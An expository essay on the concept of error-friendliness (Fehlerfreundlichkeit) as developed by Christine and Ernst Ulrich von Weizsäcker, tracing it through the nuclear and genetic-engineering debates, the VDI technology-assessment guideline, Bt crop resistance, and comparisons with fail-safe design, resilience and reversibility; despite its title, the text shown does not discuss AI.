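# Error-friendliness (Fehlerfreundlichkeit) as a standard for assessing AI

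## Where the concept came from

Error-friendliness (in German *Fehlerfreundlichkeit*) means being both prone to errors and able to survive them, so that errors can lead to learning and new development. Christine and Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker drew the idea from biology and proposed it as a standard for technology. Its opposite is error-hostile (*fehlerfeindlich*) technology, in which no error is acceptable because the damage could be deep and irreversible. The term arose in the German dispute over nuclear power and then spread to the debate over genetic engineering. Few authors appear to have applied the word itself to artificial intelligence, although others make similar arguments.

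Christine von Weizsäcker is a biologist who has worked for decades in environmental organisations on biodiversity and rules for genetic engineering. Her husband, Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker, trained in physics and biology. From 1991 he headed the Wuppertal Institute, a German centre for climate and energy research, and he later sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, as a Social Democrat.

### The nuclear dispute

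The concept belongs to technology assessment, which studies a technology's possible consequences to inform public decisions about it. *Editorial* (Grunwald, 2025) traces the field to technology's unintended and often harmful effects, such as climate change and nuclear waste. The United States Congress passed a Technology Assessment Act in 1972 and founded an office for the purpose a year later. The Bundestag decided to set up its own office only in 1989 (Grunwald, Krings and colleagues, 2025, *Back to the Roots*).

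West Germany had no parliamentary office for assessing technology when the dispute over nuclear power broke out in the mid-1970s. Opponents occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, on the Upper Rhine, in February 1975, and demonstrators and police clashed at Brokdorf, on the lower Elbe, in the autumn of 1976. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste both raised the question of what anyone could do if the decision to build turned out to be a mistake.

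In *Funkkolleg Technik*, a German radio course on judging technology, Hubig and Ropohl explain why technology had become harder to judge. Smoke from a pre-industrial ironworks harmed the neighbourhood, but people could at least partly repair the damage. Radioactive waste, by contrast, passes to later generations for a period nobody can foresee. Modern technologies also tie up so much raw material, energy and labour that a society choosing one has to give up others. A wrong choice therefore has more serious consequences than it used to, and people can hardly reverse it by the time they recognise it.

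According to a 1990 summary in the Luxembourg magazine forum, Christine von Weizsäcker held that the real danger of nuclear power lay in its error-hostility, meaning that the people who handle it must not make a single mistake. This objection does not depend on how likely a disaster is, unlike an ordinary risk calculation, which multiplies the size of a possible harm by its probability and so gives almost no weight to a sufficiently unlikely disaster. People make mistakes, so they cannot meet the condition set by a technology that is tolerable only if they make none.

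Taken literally, this goes too far. Reactor operators make small errors all the time, and the plants survive nearly all of them. American operators also learned from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and overhauled their training. The objection is much stronger when applied to the rare failure that gets past every barrier. It is also strong when applied to nuclear waste, because the decision to build the plant may itself be the error, even if nobody working there does anything wrong.

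Dirk Meyer, an economist at the Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, takes up the moral side of this in Uniforschung's *Warum wir von den Ameisen lernen können* (2007) ("Why we can learn from the ants"). He borrows the philosopher Hans Jonas's question of whether I may stake other people's interests in my wager. Meyer complains that states go to great lengths to contain and compensate small technical risks, but legalise large ones that cannot be compensated. One of his examples is German nuclear law, which he notes makes operators liable without limit in name, although the limit in practice was €2.5 billion.

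The philosopher of technology Klaus Kornwachs (2004) raises a further problem in *Ethics and Engineering*. He asks whether modern technologies force states to restrict basic rights because of the organisation they require, and mentions the control of plutonium. He does not link this to error-hostility himself, but the link is easy to draw, because a technology that allows no mistakes requires someone to watch everybody who could make one.

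### From the coinage to the essay

The editors of *forum* date the coinage to 1976 in their introduction to a reprinted article by the couple. They credit the word to Christine von Weizsäcker alone and place it in the nuclear debate. The couple's joint essay, "Fehlerfreundlichkeit", appeared in 1984 on pages 167 to 201 of *Offenheit – Zeitlichkeit – Komplexität* ("Openness, Temporality, Complexity"), a volume on the theory of open systems that Kornwachs edited. An open system exchanges energy, matter or information with its surroundings, as every organism does.

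Kornwachs gives a different origin. In *Ist das Technik oder kann das weg?* ("Is this technology or can it go?", 2021), he traces the term to biological systems theory and cites the 1984 essay. His 2004 paper had credited it to Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker. The accounts are compatible if the word was first used as an argument in a political dispute and was given a theoretical basis later, in the volume through which Kornwachs knew it. That seems most likely, though the year 1976 rests on an editorial note written fourteen years afterwards.

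In May 1986 the Weizsäckers applied the concept to genetic engineering in the magazine *Wechselwirkung*. Some scientists had defended the new technique by saying they were only continuing what evolution had always done. The Weizsäckers replied that error-friendliness matters as much in evolution as fitness, meaning how well a system performs under given conditions. This is the article that forum reprinted in part, and it defines error-friendliness as a kind of synthesis of two more familiar properties, error-proneness (the tendency of a system to produce deviations) and error tolerance (the ability to survive deviations without lasting harm). The Weizsäckers still used nuclear power as their standard example of error-hostility, and warned that dependence on genetically uniform engineered crops would be more error-hostile than ten nuclear power stations.

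The term reached English in the following decade. Christine von Weizsäcker used "error-friendliness" in the title of a chapter on the release of genetically modified organisms in Vandana Shiva and Ingunn Moser's collection *Biopolitics* (1995). *Information, evolution and "error-friendliness"* (von Weizsäcker and von Weizsäcker, 1998), a paper in *Biological Cybernetics*, starts from a theory that every piece of information needs some novelty and some confirmation, then moves to the diversity of species. It adds that technological systems should obey the same principle, so what began as a criticism of one industry had by then become a general requirement.

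### Who took it up

Meanwhile, other German-speaking authors were defending error on political and economic grounds. *Das Menschenrecht auf Irrtum* ("The Human Right to Error"), published in 1987 by the political scientist Bernd Guggenberger, argues that humans owe almost everything they have become to their capacity for error and to trial and error. Guggenberger calls the experiment "error as a method", a dry run in which people deliberately look for their mistakes to avoid making them in earnest. An experimenter who expects nothing definite cannot be unpleasantly surprised and can learn with little harm.

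In Uniforschung, Meyer quotes these passages in his plea for error-friendliness, the Weizsäckers' term. He also adds limits to the right to error. He would tolerate mainly creative errors, such as departures from routine, and excludes negligence, sabotage and the refusal to learn. The risks must be limited in space and time, people must be able to isolate the error, and the group must be able to survive it. He illustrates the principle with ants, which usually follow the strongest scent trail to food. Because they follow it only with high probability and the scent evaporates, some of them keep finding other routes. In politics, he would have governments try reforms in one federal state first. The proposal is sensible, but it applies the concept to something very different from reactors, since a parliament can still repeal a failed welfare reform even if the reform has done lasting harm.

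Christine von Weizsäcker brought the concept's concerns into official technology assessment. In 1993 the Austrian parliament published the report of its inquiry into technology assessment, which used genetic engineering as its example, and the third volume contains her introductory lecture. She cited that lecture thirty years later in an Edinburgh talk, *On Technology, Ignorance and Responsibility* (von Weizsäcker, 2023), where she also argued that in some fields new generations of a product arrive much faster than evidence about their effects. Her example is a washing powder ingredient that is found, after many years, to have left damaging sludge in rivers. When someone asks the company to stop using it, the company can reply that it stopped long ago, but nobody knows yet what the next ingredient will do.

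In a 1998 essay, which Uniforschung quotes, she had called this problem the critical relative speed of innovation. Beyond that speed, people find it difficult or impossible to steer the direction of innovation sensibly, because they spread a new product widely, or replace it with its successor, before they have seen the results of using it. She adds that natural and social surroundings are robust enough to absorb a disturbance for a while, so an early all-clear may mean only that the damage has not surfaced yet. This matters for error-friendliness because surviving an error does not help anyone learn if the signal comes too late, or if by then no one can tell which of several innovations caused it.

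### The engineers' eight values

The most concrete attempt to make error-friendliness a formal criterion concerned Guideline 3780 of the VDI (Verein Deutscher Ingenieure), the association of German engineers. The guideline sets out concepts and foundations for technology assessment. The first edition dates from March 1991, and a German-English edition, VDI's *Technikbewertung*, followed in September 2000. At its core are eight values, often drawn as an octagon. Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Begriffsbestimmungen aus dem Glossar der VDI-Richtlinie*, a teacher-training handout, lists what falls under each value, and the table gives a selection.

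| Value | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Functionality | usefulness, robustness, reliability, technical efficiency |
| Economy | a firm's costs, profits and growth |
| Prosperity | growth, employment and fair distribution in the economy as a whole |
| Safety | bodily integrity, survival of individuals and of humanity, low risk |
| Health | physical and mental well-being, life expectancy |
| Environmental quality | protection of species and landscapes, sparing use of resources |
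| Personality development | freedom of action, creativity, privacy |
| Societal quality | participation, solidarity, transparency, justice |

The list does not rank the values. They often conflict (a safer machine may cost more, for example), and whoever makes the assessment has to decide which should prevail and defend the decision. According to Kornwachs, the guideline was expressly a proposal and imposed no obligation. He thinks that removing a value leaves the assessment incomplete, but that adding one does no harm. He compares the list to an incomplete set of axioms in logic, to which another axiom can be added without contradiction as long as it does not already follow from the others.

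A ninth value must be independent of the first eight to pass that test. Kornwachs proposed error-friendliness as an addition in his 2000 book *Das Prinzip der Bedingungserhaltung* ("The Principle of Conserving Conditions"). The title refers to his ethical principle that people should conserve the conditions under which they can act responsibly. Error-friendliness fits that principle because an irreversible mistake takes options away from whoever has to act next.

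Looking back in 2021, Kornwachs argues that error-friendliness can increase safety but is not the same thing, though the two look alike at first sight. He says it concerns the bodily integrity of the people who work with a technology, and keeping the risks of operation, failure and misuse low for those people and for the institutions and social structures involved.

This is a weak reason for a separate value. A summary of the guideline in Projektlabor TU Berlin's *Anforderungen an Technologien* puts bodily integrity under safety, along with minimising the risks of operation, failure and misuse. Kornwachs's description repeats these almost item by item and adds only a concern for institutions and social structures.

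The Weizsäckers' own definition better supports the distinction between safety and error-friendliness. A system that produced no errors would be very safe, but it would not be error-friendly, because it would lack error-proneness, the source of anything new. In their 1986 article, the couple go further and argue that the real danger of genetic engineering arises when the technique seems free of risk, since only then will it spread widely enough for a civilisation to depend on it. On this view, a good safety record can even help to produce an error-hostile situation.

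Kornwachs gives up part of this advantage when he translates the concept into engineering. He defines error-friendliness in technical systems as robustness against faulty operation, commonly called "idiot-proof" design, and describes the ideal as a system that keeps working under widely varying conditions. He remarks that this could also be called error tolerance. But error tolerance is only one of the two components of error-friendliness, and the guideline already lists robustness under functionality, so a ninth value defined this way would be hard to distinguish from the existing eight.

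The VDI has not taken up the proposal. The September 2000 edition, VDI's *Technology assessment* (2000), has the same eight values, and the German standards institute DIN lists it as current in its catalogue. Kornwachs has since proposed another candidate, reversibility, partly as a way to make technical systems more error-friendly.

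## How an error-friendly system works

### The cat and the car

In the 1986 article that forum reprinted, the Weizsäckers explain error-friendliness by comparing a car with a cat. Suppose someone puts sugar water in the car's petrol and mixes hard rubber, rotten scraps or something sharp into the cat's food. The car cannot check its fuel, so it draws in the mixture until the engine stops. The cat sniffs the food, feels it, looks it over and takes a trial bite, which lets it reject most of what is bad. It can usually vomit up anything harmful it swallows. Cuts and stomach upsets heal, and the cat remembers where the danger was and what accompanied it.

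Detection, rejection and repair limit the damage, and memory makes the cat less likely to eat the same thing again. A mechanic can repair the car, but it will take in sugar water as readily as before. Its makers, however, can learn from the breakdown and fit a lock to the fuel cap. Applying the standard to technology therefore requires looking at the people who build, use and repair a machine as well as at the machine.

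The Weizsäckers find the same tolerance throughout the body. Molecules, cells and organs have spares, so when one fails, enough others remain to do its work. A body made of many cells also has room for different kinds of cell, and the Weizsäckers note that these differences originally came from errors. Spare capacity can thus also give a deviant cell the chance to become useful. In her 2023 talk, von Weizsäcker compares a complex network to a hammock, which is stable and comfortable because so many knots hold it together. She asks how many knots one can remove before falling out.

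An error-friendly system must be prone to errors as well as tolerant of them. Stones and rivers also tolerate errors, but for the Weizsäckers, error-proneness is the decisive difference between a stone and a living thing. Unlike organisms, which constantly produce deviations, a stone produces none, so its robustness never leads to anything new.

"Error" here covers both disturbances from outside, such as bad food, and deviations that the organism itself produces, such as a miscopied gene. The cat example shows how an organism copes with disturbances, but not where anything new comes from. The Weizsäckers use evolution to explain that.

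### Mutation, isolation and selection

Mutation produces deviations by changing an organism's hereditary material. Isolation separates populations, which stops a bad variant from spreading everywhere and protects an unusual one from competitors that would displace it. Selection favours the organisms that leave the most surviving offspring under the conditions of the time. For example, a few mainland birds might settle on an island and have some young with unusually thick beaks. These young can persist on the island, whereas better feeders might soon have crowded them out on the mainland. If a drought later leaves only hard seeds, their descendants have an advantage.

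The Weizsäckers complain that evolutionary theory gives selection too much weight. They regard evolution as the growth of life's abundance, but selection by itself only chooses among existing variants. In their scheme, selection passes on fitness, while mutation and isolation pass on error-friendliness. Fitness relates mostly to the past, because the fit are those whose descendants are alive today, whereas error-friendliness relates to the future and its surprises.

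Fitness and error-friendliness also limit each other. A species that fits its present conditions too exactly stagnates, and it fails when those conditions change. A system that is too error-prone cannot function and collapses.

In biology, the formal counterpart to this collapse is the error threshold, from the chemist Manfred Eigen's "quasispecies" model. In the simplest version, one genetic sequence reproduces σ times as fast as every other. If each copy has probability Q of being perfect, the sequence persists only while σ × Q is greater than 1. With σ = 10, it disappears once fewer than one copy in ten is perfect, even though selection still favours it, because it no longer produces enough accurate copies to maintain itself.

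The Weizsäckers' article contains no rule for the right balance, and the balance probably varies. Rajon, Masel and Lindquist (2011), in *Evolution of molecular error rates and the consequences for evolvability*, consider the errors that cells make when they turn genes into gene products. Organisms can make fewer of these errors overall, for example by proofreading, or evolve so that each error does little harm. Making each error harmless takes strong selection at every place where one could occur, so it evolves only in large populations. This complicates a general principle drawn from biology, because some organisms evidently survive by making fewer errors rather than tolerating more.

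### Novelty and confirmation

In their 1998 paper, von Weizsäcker and von Weizsäcker describe a similar balance in more general terms. They build on an idea that Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker published in 1974, that information has two complementary components, novelty and confirmation. Like the product of two factors, information is zero whenever either component is zero. A reader learns nothing from a letter in a language she does not know, because the letter is entirely new to her and connects with nothing she knows. She also learns nothing from a second copy of yesterday's letter, because it only confirms what she has already read.

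Genetic information also needs both novelty and confirmation. A perfect copy of a parent's genome contains nothing new, and a random string of genetic letters has no confirmation, because no ancestor ever lived with it. Error-proneness clearly corresponds to novelty. Error tolerance corresponds less closely to confirmation, because tolerance only lets a new variant survive, while confirmation means that the variant fits in with what already works. The rule also excludes only the extremes, so it does not help anyone choose between two systems that have some of each. Roli, Braccini and Stano (2024) similarly describe error as a source of novelty that can lead a complex system to reorganise.

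The paper's examples of error-friendliness in nature are the separation of species, by geography or behaviour, and recessive genes. People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A recessive variant takes effect only in someone with two copies, so selection cannot act on a single copy. The Weizsäckers suggest that this protects diversity, which selection alone would reduce.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this protection is. Suppose that a harmful recessive variant makes up 1% of all copies of a gene, and that people choose partners without regard to it. The chance of inheriting it from both parents is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The chance of inheriting it from exactly one parent is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%. Among 10,000 people, 198 would carry one copy and one would carry two, so 198 of the 200 copies, or 99%, are hidden from selection. Even if nobody with two copies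 ever had children, the variant's frequency would fall only from 1% to about 0.99% in a generation, and it would take 100 generations to halve.

The protection weakens only slowly as a variant becomes more common. At a frequency of 5%, selection still acts on just 0.25% of individuals, according to Frozen Evolution's *Stable persistence of recessive harmful alleles with very high frequency*, part of a textbook on evolution. But recessivity also hides useful variants from selection. Selection promotes a rare useful variant much more slowly if it is recessive, as Frozen Evolution explains elsewhere, so chance may eliminate it before it can spread.

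Many recessive variants produce an inactive protein, and one working copy of the gene is often enough, so we cannot conclude that recessivity exists to protect diversity. Masking defective copies may still make frequent errors easier to bear. *Error threshold in the evolution of diploid organisms* (1996) extends Eigen's model to organisms with paired genes and finds that dominance, the counterpart of recessivity, can protect the original variants from the collapse.

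### Uniform crops and the danger of success

The Weizsäckers applied this theory to genetically engineered crops years before farmers grew any commercially. Breeders would insert a single gene, such as one for pest resistance, into one plant cell, multiply the cell and grow seed from it. Whole fields of plants would then have identical genes. Economic pressure would push farmers towards the most profitable seed, until society depended on it.

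If a pest then became resistant to the toxin in the plants, the immediate damage would be large because every field would contain the same plants. People would need an affordable remedy at once and would turn to the technology of the day, another engineered crop, which could easily cause the next failure. The Weizsäckers feared an avalanche of such remedies that would irreversibly, perhaps fatally, damage the ability of natural ecosystems to keep evolving. They did not think gene banks, which store genetic material for later use, could prevent this, because a bank holds far less variety than a wild population.

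This is why they feared widespread success more than accidents. They considered genetic engineering in 1986 to be still error-friendly because it was small in scale and its practitioners were alert to errors.

Farmers have since tested much of this. In 1996 they began planting crops with genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which make the plants produce proteins toxic to certain insects. By 2019 they had planted a cumulative total of over a billion hectares, according to *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*. Some pests evolved resistance, the kind of failure the Weizsäckers had identified a decade before the crops arrived. Cases in which resistant pests made a Bt crop noticeably less effective in the field rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020. Tabashnik and Carriere (2025) put the number at 31 or more in *Rootworm resistance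 to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*.

The corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots, shows how success can contribute to failure. Iowa State University's *Too much of a good thing* describes an analysis of seed-use data and 12 years of field trials from ten American states. Researchers compared root damage in Bt and ordinary maize to estimate how well the Bt proteins worked. The proteins' efficacy fell from 92% in 2005, two years after rootworm-resistant maize came on the market, to 80% in 2016.

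Farmers planted too much rootworm-resistant Bt maize. In Indiana, Michigan and Ohio, where crop rotation already keeps the rootworm down, about half of the maize had the Bt trait between 2014 and 2016. The best rate for farmers would have been 18%, which would have saved them $99 million a year. Beckwith's *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt* puts American farmers' losses from overuse at an estimated $1.6 billion. In Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025), the economist David Hennessy points out that individual farmers do not consider how the pest's increasing resistance harms others. Many also planted more of the seed than was best for their own profits. The entomologist Erin Hodgson, who also worked on the study, explains that they kept planting it, whatever their pest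 pressure, because it had worked so well.

The prediction that a resistant pest would hit every field has held up less well. Bt crops share a toxin, not a whole genome, and pests vary from place to place. *Western corn rootworm adult activity and immigrant resistance to Bt traits* reports that in 2023, rootworm from two of four first-year maize fields were highly resistant to one Bt protein, and those from only one field were highly resistant to another. An efficacy of 80% after 13 years is also a gradual loss, not the sudden emergency the Weizsäckers imagined.

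The chain of remedies the Weizsäckers expected is partly visible. Seed companies developed pyramids, plants that combine several traits against the same pest. Since 2022, farmers have been able to buy maize that adds RNA interference, which silences a gene the insect needs. *Bt in the Spotlight* reports that it works in the field even against Bt-resistant rootworm. Tabashnik and Carriere analysed 998 data values from 12 field studies and found that such pyramids work less well where rootworm already resists their Bt proteins. Here existing resistance weakens the new remedy, whereas the Weizsäckers expected the remedy itself to cause a new failure. Research by the entomologist Aaron Gassmann comes closer to their prediction. According to Iowa State University, he found that rootworm resistant to one trait in a pyramid tends to develop resistance to the other.

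However, the 1986 argument leaves out the possibility that people might foresee the failure. According to *Towards evolutionary predictions*, the planners expected resistance from the beginning. They chose toxins against which resistance was rare and recessive, and regulators made refuges compulsory. A refuge is an area of plants without the toxin, where ordinary insects survive and mate with the few resistant ones from the Bt crop. Their offspring have only one copy of the resistance variant, so the toxin still kills them if the variant is fully recessive. Recessivity helps the farmer here because selection can hardly promote the variant while it is rare, even though it is useful to the insect.

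A refuge is a good example of error-friendliness because farmers accept some pest damage to keep non-resistant insects alive. Gassmann recommends a refuge larger than the usual 5% of a field. *Unravelling the Genetic Basis of Insect Resistance in Maize* also calls for combining Bt maize with crop rotation and biological control, which would make farmers less dependent on any one method.

The ecological avalanche has not followed so far. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* lists benefits of Bt crops that include less insecticide spraying, fewer pests across whole landscapes and even pest eradication. The rootworm studies measure root damage, yields and profits, so they cannot rule out slower harm to ecosystems. The Weizsäckers were right about resistance and overuse, but they underestimated how far people could prepare for both.

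### Can evolution supply a norm?

Even a perfect forecast about crops would not prove that technology should work the way evolution does. The cat survives its bad meal and learns from it, but a population can adapt without its survivors learning anything, because individuals with less suitable genes die early or have fewer offspring.

Geneticists calculate the substitution cost as L = (Wₒₚₜ − W) / Wₒₚₜ, where Wₒₚₜ is the fitness of an individual with the best genes and W is the population's average fitness. If the average is 90% of the best, L is 0.1. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* explains that under hard selection, where unfit organisms die regardless of how their rivals fare, the cost is proportional to the number of organisms that selection eliminates while a better variant replaces a worse one. Under soft selection, organisms compete for a limited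 number of places, and many would have died anyway.

A species can lose a tenth of its members and recover, but that does not make the loss tolerable for those members, and no society could accept such losses as a way to learn. In Uniforschung, the economist Dirk Meyer sets the condition that the group must be able to survive an error. This condition is too weak, because a group can survive the deaths of many of its members. A standard for technology also has to limit how much harm individuals may be made to bear, and biology contains no such limit.

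The Weizsäckers' claim that successful species have both fitness and error-friendliness is nearly circular if success just means survival. Most species that ever lived are extinct, although mutation and isolation affected them too.

Meyer bases the duty to future generations on a moral commitment, which he calls an ethical construct, because people have no biological instinct to fulfil it. He notes that evolutionary psychologists have found altruism towards relatives and towards friends who return favours, but no reliable mechanism for preserving the species.

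A more modest argument for error-friendliness avoids these problems. People cannot foresee all the conditions in which they will use a technology, and they want to be able to correct their mistakes, so they have good reason to keep errors local and alternatives available, whether or not organisms do anything similar. Evolution can still provide evidence that variety and separation help living things cope with surprises, but people have to decide which losses are acceptable.

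### When technology outruns knowledge

Correcting mistakes also takes time, which is the point of Christine von Weizsäcker's critical speed of innovation. Meyer notes that once new products appear faster than people learn their effects, a ban can come too late. In 2007 he left open whether the ban on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, had come too late. The ozone layer has since begun to recover, so the ban seems to have come in time.

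In her 2023 talk, von Weizsäcker explains why the pace does not correct itself. The fastest process often takes the lead, which makes assessments hasty and narrow and pushes aside anything that slows it down, such as public participation. Researchers and companies also benefit early, before anyone has properly investigated the benefits and risks for everyone else. People then weigh "unquestionable benefits" against "hypothetical risks".

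Rootworm-resistant maize fits this account only in part. The version with RNA interference went on sale three years before Tabashnik and Carriere published their analysis of how existing resistance weakens it. But scientists had been reporting resistance to the original Bt maize since about 2010, and farmers in the eastern states were still planting far too much of it in 2016, although the knowledge was available by then. Seed companies usually sold the Bt trait together with other qualities that farmers wanted, such as high yield and drought resistance, so even farmers who knew about the problem had little opportunity to buy those qualities without the Bt trait.

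## How it differs from fail-safe design, resilience and reversibility

Engineers and ecologists have their own concepts for dealing with errors. These are easy to confuse with error-friendliness, but they differ in what happens after something goes wrong.

| Concept | What happens after an error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe design | The system enters a safe state, usually by stopping | A railway signal turns red when its control circuit loses power |
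| Fault tolerance | The system keeps working | Two computers outvote a faulty third |
| Resilience | The system absorbs the disturbance and recovers or reorganises | A forest grows back after an insect outbreak |
| Reversibility | People can withdraw the technology at tolerable cost | A pilot switches off the autopilot |
| Error-friendliness | The system survives, and the error can lead to something new | Birds with unusual beaks survive on an island and later do well in a drought |

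A system can have just one of these properties or several. A chemical plant, for example, may keep running after one pump fails and shut down safely if a second fails.

### Stopping and carrying on

In fail-safe design, engineers assume that parts will fail and build the system so that a failure automatically puts it in the least harmful state. If a railway signal fails, for example, the system stops trains, because a delay does less harm than a possible collision.

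Fail-safe design only works if there is a safe state, and an aircraft in flight has none because it cannot stop. Engineers also need to know how the parts can fail. FernUniversität in Hagen's course text *Sicherheitsgerichtete Echtzeitsysteme I* explains that engineers cannot really make a single channel of microelectronics fail-safe, because highly integrated circuits fail in so many ways. Manufacturers still sell single-channel controllers for safety work.

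Engineers use fault tolerance where stopping is dangerous or too expensive. The ISO 25010 standard, cited in Ringwelski's *Fehlertoleranz in eingebetteten Systemen*, describes this for software as maintaining a specified level of performance despite faults. Diagnosing and treating faults takes more equipment than the task itself needs, and TU München's *Echtzeitsysteme* (2009) calls this extra equipment redundancy.

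Suppose that three identical computers calculate the same result, and a voting device passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. Each computer has a probability of 0.01 of failing during a flight, the failures are independent, and the voting device never fails. The system fails if exactly two computers fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298

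The system is therefore about 34 times less likely to fail than a single computer. Now add a fault that all three share, such as a programming mistake, with a probability of 0.001. All three computers then fail together, so voting does not help, and the probability of failure becomes:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0013

This probability is more than four times as high as before, although the shared fault is only one-tenth as likely as the failure of any one computer. Using five computers instead of three would reduce it only to about 0.00101, and no number of copies could bring it below 0.001. Replacing one of the three with a different design would not be enough either, because the two with the mistake would outvote it. All three designs would have to differ, and even then they might share an error if their designers worked from the same faulty specification.

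In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective software update that disrupted airports and hospitals around the world. The company promised this would never happen again. The historian of technology Martina Heßler, whom Scharf interviewed in *Design Shows That Machines Aren't Flawless*, thinks nobody can keep such a promise and that the company should have explained how to prepare for the next failure.

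The Weizsäckers had the same worry about fields of genetically identical crops. But majority voting also differs from error-friendliness because it discards the minority's result, even when that is the only correct answer, whereas isolation protects unusual variants. Voting is clearly the better choice for flight computers, which shouldn't try out variants with passengers on board.

### Accidents that safeguards may not prevent

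The calculation also depends on engineers knowing which faults to count. In *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow doubts that they always can, arguing that two or more failures, even small ones, can interact in ways nobody anticipated. For example, a leaking seal might wet a sensor, whose false reading makes an automatic system shut down a working pump. Engineers may have prepared for each failure but not for the combination, and the operators see readings that make no sense. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last with little slack or delay, the failure spreads before anyone understands it.

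Perrow calls such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards may not prevent them, since every safeguard makes the system more complex and gives failures new ways to interact. Perrow's examples include Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to this argument with examples of organisations that run hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology far more reliably than organisation theory predicts. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on field research in American air traffic control, on nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and at a Californian electricity company whose grid included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

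Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that flight operations on aircraft carriers took place in the least stable environment of anything they studied. They explain that nobody on or off the ship can know every task that safe flying requires, so the crew divides the work among smaller units. They had expected a steep military hierarchy that did everything by the book, and were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day.

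This is good evidence that organisation can make up for much of what worried Perrow. It does not refute him, because he allows that normal accidents may be rare, and decades can easily pass without a rare accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* finds limitations in both positions but considers Perrow unnecessarily pessimistic.

The research also weakens Christine von Weizsäcker's objection to nuclear power, because a well-run organisation can catch its members' mistakes. But the organisation has to keep doing so for as long as the technology exists, and it must learn without ever suffering the worst accident. Perrow's analysis suggests making systems less tightly coupled where possible, which gives people time to react and keeps failures local, much as isolation does.

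### Resilience and stability

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguishes stability from resilience, which people often confuse. He defines stability as the ability of a system to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still maintain the same relationships between populations.

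Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks balsam fir in eastern Canada. It is usually very rare, but it had broken out six times since the early 1700s, each time when a run of dry years coincided with plenty of mature fir. Each outbreak destroyed much of that fir, then young fir grew up and the cycle began again. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch, so these trees persist only because the budworm keeps killing fir. The enormous fluctuations in budworm numbers make the system unstable, but they also keep all the species in the forest.

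Fishing on the Great Lakes shows how a system can seem steady while losing resilience. Holling reports that the yearly catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout had almost disappeared. The trigger may have been the sea lamprey, a predatory fish that was still very rare there. In Holling's view, fishing had gradually reduced the trout's capacity to absorb a shock, and something else would have caused the collapse without the lamprey. This resembles the Weizsäckers' warning about success, because years of good catches gave people no obvious sign of trouble.

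To show how one might measure stability and resilience, Holling imagines a ball, representing the system, in a bowl with a slice missing from one side. Stability depends on how strongly the sloping sides push the ball back to the bottom. Resilience depends on how large an area the ball can move in without escaping through the gap, and on how high the gap's lowest point is. Holling admits that measuring this in a real ecosystem would usually take far more knowledge than anyone has.

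Holling comes closest to error-friendliness when he explains where resilience comes from. He cites an experiment with predatory mites and the plant-eating mites they fed on. The mites' numbers fluctuated more and more when they could move freely around a small enclosure. After the experimenters added barriers, the two species continued to coexist, because mites from crowded places could resettle places where others had died out. The barriers worked like the isolation in the Weizsäckers' scheme, but they had to be incomplete to allow resettlement.

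Variety within a population also helps, because some types survive when numbers are low and others can exploit a sudden opportunity. Holling concludes that people managing natural resources should keep their options open and assume that unexpected things will happen.

But resilience does not require anything new to develop. Holling judges it by whether existing relationships persist, whereas the Weizsäckers value errors partly because they change things. Resilience is also not always desirable. Holling notes that insect pests, which vary a great deal and spread easily, are extremely difficult to exterminate. Error-friendliness can be undesirable too, as with the rootworm that evolved resistance to Bt maize, so anyone using either concept has to say whose survival matters.

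Resilience later became a goal for technology as well. Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* points to Amory and Hunter Lovins's book *Brittle Power*, which calls for a "design science of resilience" and acknowledges Holling's influence.

### Kornwachs on withdrawing a technology

Reversibility concerns whether people can get rid of a technology. Kornwachs calls a technology weakly reversible if people can replace all or part of it with something that works at least as well, and dispose of the old technology with tolerable effort. It is strongly reversible if they can switch it off, dismantle it and dispose of it without greatly impairing the larger system.

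His example of strong reversibility is an autopilot, which the pilot can switch off at any time to fly manually. A fighter jet's servo controls are different, because the pilot would lose control without them. But if pilots lost the skill to fly manually, the autopilot would become less reversible without any change to the machine.

Kornwachs distinguishes four levels at which people can withdraw a technology. In aviation, they might withdraw a component (the autopilot's computer), a subsystem (the autopilot), the organisational shell (such as data and links to satellite navigation) or the whole technology (the aircraft, crew and flight plan together). The organisational shell is everything around a device that it needs to work. For a car, this includes roads, fuel supplies, traffic rules and trained drivers.

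At each level, people may just switch the technology off, also dismantle it, or dismantle and dispose of it. They either bring in a new replacement or let an existing technology take over. The four levels, three steps and two options give 24 cases.

He grades reversibility again in this scheme, but not quite consistently with his first definition. Reversible components now count as weak reversibility, reversible subsystems as medium, and a replaceable organisational shell or whole technology as strong. The autopilot, his example of strong reversibility, is a subsystem, so it would now count only as medium. His first definition is more useful because it depends on whether people can manage without the technology, not just on how much of it they can remove.

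The internet shows that a technology can cope well with errors and still be irreversible. It survives many failures, and people can change the connections between its parts without disrupting its main function. But so much of the world's communication depends on it that Kornwachs considers the consequences of removing its cables and radio links unthinkable. He therefore calls it strongly irreversible.

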